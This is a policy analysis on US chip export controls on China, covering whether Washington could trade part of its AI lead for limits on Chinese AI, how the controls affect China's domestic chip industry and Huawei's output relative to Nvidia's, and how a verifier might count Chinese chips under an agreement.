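Using up the lead means slowing American development to allow more time for safety research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog described *Plan A* as a decision to use some of the American lead for several years of safety research, knowing that China would "cheat at the margins and eventually leave". This description is more pessimistic than the plan itself, and perhaps more realistic. The reader accepts that China would cheat and asks whether the research is still worth it. It could be, even if China gained on the United States, if it made advanced AI much safer for everyone.

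Alternatively, the United States can trade part of its lead by loosening the controls in return for limits on Chinese AI. This responds most directly to the provocation argument, because it would make the agreement more valuable to China. It would also answer the complaint that safety is a pretext. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new international AI organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as a criticism of the chip controls. An agreement that gave China better access to chips would be hard to describe as denying it technology.

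Remote access to chips might be the best thing to trade, because the chips' owners could withdraw it the same day if China broke the agreement. By ChinaTalk's figures, rented chips made up about 36 percent of China's compute before the November rule, so the threat to withdraw them would be serious. A covert project would also be hard to hide in a foreign data centre that kept records of its customers' use.

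The November rule can therefore be read as a new bargaining asset, since the United States could now offer to lift it. But there is little sign that officials intended this. They asked for nothing in return when they imposed the rule, and after Shenzhen, Bessent described curtailed remote access as a proper restriction, not as a possible concession.

A concession also has to be believable. American policy on the H20 and H200 has changed several times since 2025, and the administration was divided in November over how to regulate chip sales abroad. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reported that Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, though Bessent later played down their differences. If Chinese leaders expect the next dispute to end their access, they will not give up much to get it. The United States could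 restore access in stages as inspections succeeded, so that neither side had to risk much at once.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said he expected both governments to start with easier subjects such as farm goods. That would let them build some trust before discussing AI and chips, but the American lead that Washington might trade could be smaller by then.

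## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

The United States can trade away part of its lead only while China cannot replace the chips that the controls block. Critics argue that the controls help China replace them sooner, because companies that cannot buy chips abroad have to find them at home. These critics make three claims: the controls lead China to want its own chips more, to spend more on them, and to produce more of them than it otherwise would.

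Chinese customers clearly want domestic chips more than they used to, but studies of company spending have reached conflicting results. Production has grown fast, but restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory still keep it far below the American level. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### What Beijing wanted before 2022

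The Chinese government wanted its own chips long before the controls. In 2014 and 2015 it began its most ambitious programme yet, which aimed to make 70 percent of the country's chips at home by the end of 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) notes that a national AI plan in 2017 named hardware as one of China's weak points. China missed the 70 percent target, reaching only about 30 percent. Chinese companies had generally preferred foreign chips because they were better, and decades of official pressure had done little to change that.

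The controls gave these companies a reason of their own to switch. A company that depends on Nvidia can lose its supply whenever Washington changes the rules, as happened to buyers of the H20 in April 2025. CSIS argues that this risk has aligned Chinese customers with Chinese chipmakers in a way that industrial policy never did. In November 2026 the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Tao that a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips could speed up the move to domestic ones.

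Beijing has also become more willing to reject foreign chips. By the time the Trump administration agreed to H200 sales, the Chinese government had switched to promoting domestic chips, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). CSIS reports that officials encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and were planning to cap imports of advanced AI chips. Companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026).

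The policy is good evidence of how much Beijing values independence, because it holds back Chinese AI companies. They are short of compute, and an H200 is about twice as fast as Huawei's newest chip.

It is harder to know how much of this the controls caused. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that the United States never restricted exports of solar cell manufacturing equipment, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. One Chinese company, Naura, is a leading supplier of equipment for both solar cells and chips. CSIS thinks China has done less well in chipmaking equipment mainly because that equipment is much more complex. China would therefore probably have tried to replace American chips anyway. But it had been trying since at least 2014 without persuading its own companies to buy Chinese replacements, and the controls helped persuade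 them.

### Whether China spends more

Chinese public spending on chips since 2014 is estimated at $150 billion. This includes a $47.5 billion fund announced in May 2024, which CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes as the third round of state investment in a decade. Because the programme predates the controls, nobody can say how much smaller the 2024 fund would have been without them.

Economists have also studied this question at the level of individual companies, and the largest effects they have found followed an older American rule. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses, after dropping 18 of the 77 product categories in its draft. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods BIS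 dropped. Relative to the second group, the first raised their spending on research and development (R&D) by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded even more strongly, more than quadrupling their patent applications in the restricted technologies. The share of suppliers applying for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points, so a small group of firms may account for much of the increase.

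The comparison between the two lists of goods is clever but imperfect, because BIS kept the goods with the greatest military value, and Beijing may have been about to support those industries anyway. The firms had followed similar trends before 2007, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Studies of the Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies, give the critics less support. In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) matched Chinese firms on the list with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022. They found no significant change in the listed firms' R&D spending, while their total assets fell. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that the R&D intensity of Chinese manufacturers rose by 16.6 percent in the year after they were listed. But R&D intensity is R&D spending divided by a measure of the firm's size, so it also rises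 when a firm shrinks and its R&D spending holds steady.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used financial records of public and private companies from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. If a company's assets fall by 36 percent and its R&D budget stays the same, its ratio of R&D to assets rises by 56 percent without any extra research.

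Huawei's R&D budget grew more slowly after the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019, although Huawei is the usual example of a company that responded to sanctions by spending more. The budget rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang, or about 12 percent a year. It had grown by about 19 percent a year in the three years before 2018.

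The evidence from patents is similar. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that firms added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 applied for 9.9 percent fewer patents than similar unlisted firms, or 14 percent fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. But firms in the fields that supply the sanctioned technologies applied for slightly more patents.

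The studies therefore agree more about suppliers than about the companies that lose access to American goods. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, found that listed Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, which helps explain why Chinese suppliers gain. The listed companies also bought more from other foreign companies. The American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value but did not significantly cut their investment in equipment and buildings.

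None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls, which ban a whole class of chips from China and so give every Chinese chip designer a protected market. When the United States puts a single company on the Entity List, that company's Chinese rivals can still buy American goods and take its customers. Studies of the Entity List may therefore understate how much the chip controls encourage Chinese chipmakers.

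### A growing share of the Chinese market

Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, or 41 percent, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia had 55 percent, down from about 95 percent before the controls. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34 percent and Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Four other Chinese companies, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, had a combined 19 percent.

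Other estimates show a faster change. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the domestic share above 50 percent in July. According to ABC News, the brokerage Bernstein predicted that Nvidia would have about 8 percent of the market in 2026, but that looks unlikely given Nvidia's 34 percent share in the first half of the year.

Market share exaggerates Chinese progress because it also rises when Nvidia sells less. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in China in the first half of 2026, which was 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. If it had shipped as many as before, the same Chinese output would have given the five companies about 37 percent of the market instead of 47 percent. The figures also count cards, not compute, and most Chinese cards are slower. (By Grunewald's estimate, few of Nvidia's cards can have been H200s.)

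Even so, Huawei shipped 572,000 cards in those six months, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Production is growing quickly, and Chinese customers still want more chips than they can get, as Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China told the Associated Press.

### Chip controls raise demand and tool controls limit supply

A chipmaker can sell only as many chips as customers want and its factories can make. Before the controls, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia chips, so few wanted Huawei's. The chip controls removed most of that competition. Huawei can now sell nearly everything it makes, so its sales are limited by how much its suppliers can produce.

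The chip controls have probably increased Chinese output, but they cannot increase it much further in the short run. Another ban on Nvidia chips would bring Huawei customers it could not supply. Over several years, the extra demand could still pay for new factories, and it gives investors confidence that the chips will sell.

The restrictions on tools and memory, by contrast, slow China's chip industry, because they act on the part of the process that is now holding Huawei back. People who argue about whether "the controls" help or hurt the industry often fail to separate these restrictions from those on chips. A country that wanted to keep China dependent would restrict tools and sell chips, while the reverse would do the most to create a competitor.

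While the shortage lasts, Nvidia's sales in China take little business from Huawei, but that would change if Chinese factories caught up with demand.

Controls on chipmaking tools create demand for Chinese tools. Chinese companies supplied about 10 to 15 percent of China's chipmaking equipment before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, according to CSIS. They supply 40 percent of the equipment for etching, which removes material from a chip, and thin-film deposition, which adds layers to it. Chinese chipmakers have begun replacing even the American tools they can still buy. But CSIS thinks the gains are mostly in equipment for older types of chip, and AI chips need the tools that are hardest to copy.

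The tool controls also depend on allies. Crosignani and colleagues describe how Chinese companies responded to the American restrictions by buying more lithography machines from ASML, and how the Dutch government took several years to restrict those as well.

### Why Chinese factories fall short

The first difficulty is lithography. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use the very short wavelength of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very fine circuit patterns. SMIC uses older machines that need several exposures to print each fine pattern, which takes longer, costs more and creates more opportunities for error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

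Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. If it worked reliably in a factory, it would remove the most important tool bottleneck. Epoch AI does not expect that until after 2030. A telecom expert quoted by Tao in the Chinese state press also named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

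Because SMIC's transistors take up more room, Huawei needs more silicon to get the same computing power. That leads to the problem of yield, the share of chips that work. Defects fall at random across a silicon wafer, so a large die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to contain one than a small die. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area, the yield is roughly

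Y = e^(−D × A).

In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimetres, about the largest that a lithography machine can print, would have a yield of 12 percent. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. At that defect density, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. Real yields could be higher, because designers can switch off the faulty parts of a die. Blablová and Rahman cited reports in 2025 that SMIC's yields were below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent for TSMC.

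Even with these yields, SMIC can probably make enough processors, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory now limits production more. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers, and it expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

China's leading memory company, CXMT, has only recently begun to make HBM in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American memory rule took full effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of those stacks in 2026.

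The different kinds of memory in Huawei's chips show how much it still depends on foreign supplies. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably made by CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
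| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips need foreign HBM, and only 16 percent use Chinese HBM. The estimate for smuggled memory is very rough. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sell to Chinese buyers, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte.

Some of Huawei's processors were also made abroad. Blablová and Rahman report an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. (TSMC says it followed the rules, and it has stopped supplying Sophgo, the company that placed the orders.) Each die provides about 0.38 H100e, so 2 million could provide around 600,000 H100e even if a fifth failed during assembly. That is nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Statistics would normally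 count these dies as Chinese-made chips, so part of China's apparent success in replacing foreign chips came from evading the controls.

### Under 4 percent of Nvidia's output

*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, a forecast Epoch AI updated in September 2026, estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips would provide about 880,000 H100 equivalents of compute in 2026, while Nvidia's 5.9 million would provide 23 million. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4 percent as much compute, or at most 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. If Huawei has no foreign memory, the forecast puts its share at about 1 percent in 2028.

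The 2026 figure includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled memory, and the 750,000 chips that use slower memory, while the 2028 figure includes only chips with Chinese HBM. The difference between them therefore does not mean that Chinese production will collapse. If only chips with Chinese HBM are counted in both years, Huawei's share rises from about half a percent in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028.

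Epoch AI divides the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei into two parts, memory supply and computing per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, for a total gap of nearly 200 to one (73 × 2.7). By 2028 growth in Chinese memory production cuts the memory gap to 11 to one, but Nvidia's improved chips do nine times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, so the total gap is still about 100 to one (11 × 9).

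The estimate for 2028 may be somewhat low. If Huawei kept making 750,000 chips a year with slower memory, it would add about 380,000 H100e, raising its share by about 0.4 percentage points. If it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies could supply, which would cost over $40 billion, its share would reach about 11 percent. Ascend chips also compare better on memory speed, and by that measure Huawei's share would be about 3 percent.

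Epoch AI's figures compare Huawei with Nvidia rather than China with the United States. They leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors, although Huawei accounts for only about 60 percent of the shipments of the five leading Chinese companies. They also leave out American chips that Nvidia does not make, such as Google's. Neither omission could bring the 25-to-one gap close to equality.

Epoch AI's forecast already accounts for most of Huawei's ambitious targets. Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the same number as in the forecast. It also expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. It plans to double performance per chip in each of the next two generations. Even then, the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would only come close to an Nvidia chip from 2024.

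Huawei could make up for some of this by connecting more chips. It plans to sell systems of 8,192 chips in late 2026 and 15,488 a year later, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. Huawei may compete best here, but distant chips have to communicate over crowded shared connections, so software must keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei's software is still a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

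Huawei's software could improve faster than its hardware. The chip controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to work around the software's faults and report them, and Huawei can use what it learns to improve both the software and its next chips. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way. If the controls do speed up Chinese progress beyond what the production figures show, software is a likely place for that extra progress.

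Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies vertically to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. The United States does not control many of the tools needed for this. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. But it does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and stacking makes the yield problem worse. If 12 percent of large dies work, only about 1 percent of random pairs have two working dies.

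Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, on the optimistic assumption that 18 times as many wafers are used for HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. That output would be at least 13 times Huawei's in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

The controls have probably increased chip production in Chinese factories, because SMIC now makes processors that Huawei would otherwise have ordered from TSMC. But they probably haven't given China more compute. Without any controls, Huawei could use TSMC's factories and Korean memory, and its customers could also buy from Nvidia.

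### Chips with no American sales records

Domestic production matters more for verification than these small percentages suggest. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Six months of that output would equal the 500,000 H100e of the covert project in *Plan A*. China would not need to smuggle these chips, and no American company would have a list of the buyers.

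Outsiders already have trouble counting these chips, because customs records do not cover chips that never cross a border. Epoch AI instead estimates Huawei's output from how much memory it can get. If Huawei's true output in 2026 were 6 percent of Nvidia's instead of just under 4 percent, it would exceed the central estimate by about 500,000 H100e. An error within Epoch AI's range could therefore be as large as the covert project.

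Market researchers disagree by similar amounts. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese firm, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips for cloud computing in 2026, up 136 percent from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, but IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards that year. Much of the difference probably comes from which chips each firm includes. But if China declared its stock of chips under an agreement, a verifier would need to know which count was right to tell whether any were missing.

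For now, foreign suppliers' records can provide a partial check on China's chip output. SMIC still depends on imported lithography machines, and the number of machines limits how many advanced wafers it can process, so ASML's records could help analysts set a ceiling on Chinese output. Those records will be less useful if Chinese lithography machines replace ASML's, and the same is true of Korean suppliers' records as CXMT replaces them in memory. If China succeeded in replacing foreign suppliers, the American lead would shrink and its size would be harder to estimate.

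Inefficient chips would make a covert project easier for a verifier to detect, because the project would need a larger power supply, which is harder to hide from satellites. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910B, a chip from 2022, needs about 2.4 times as much electricity as Nvidia's B200 for the same amount of 16-bit computing. Newer Chinese chips should gradually reduce this advantage for verifiers.

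If Beijing consented, the simplest place to count Chinese chips would be at the factory. Only a few companies make advanced processors and HBM in China, so inspectors could compare the wafers entering SMIC with the memory leaving CXMT and the finished chips Huawei delivers. Huawei is also building its own factories, according to SemiAnalysis, and inspectors would need access to those too. But factory inspections would expose the yields and shortages that China has most reason to hide from BIS.
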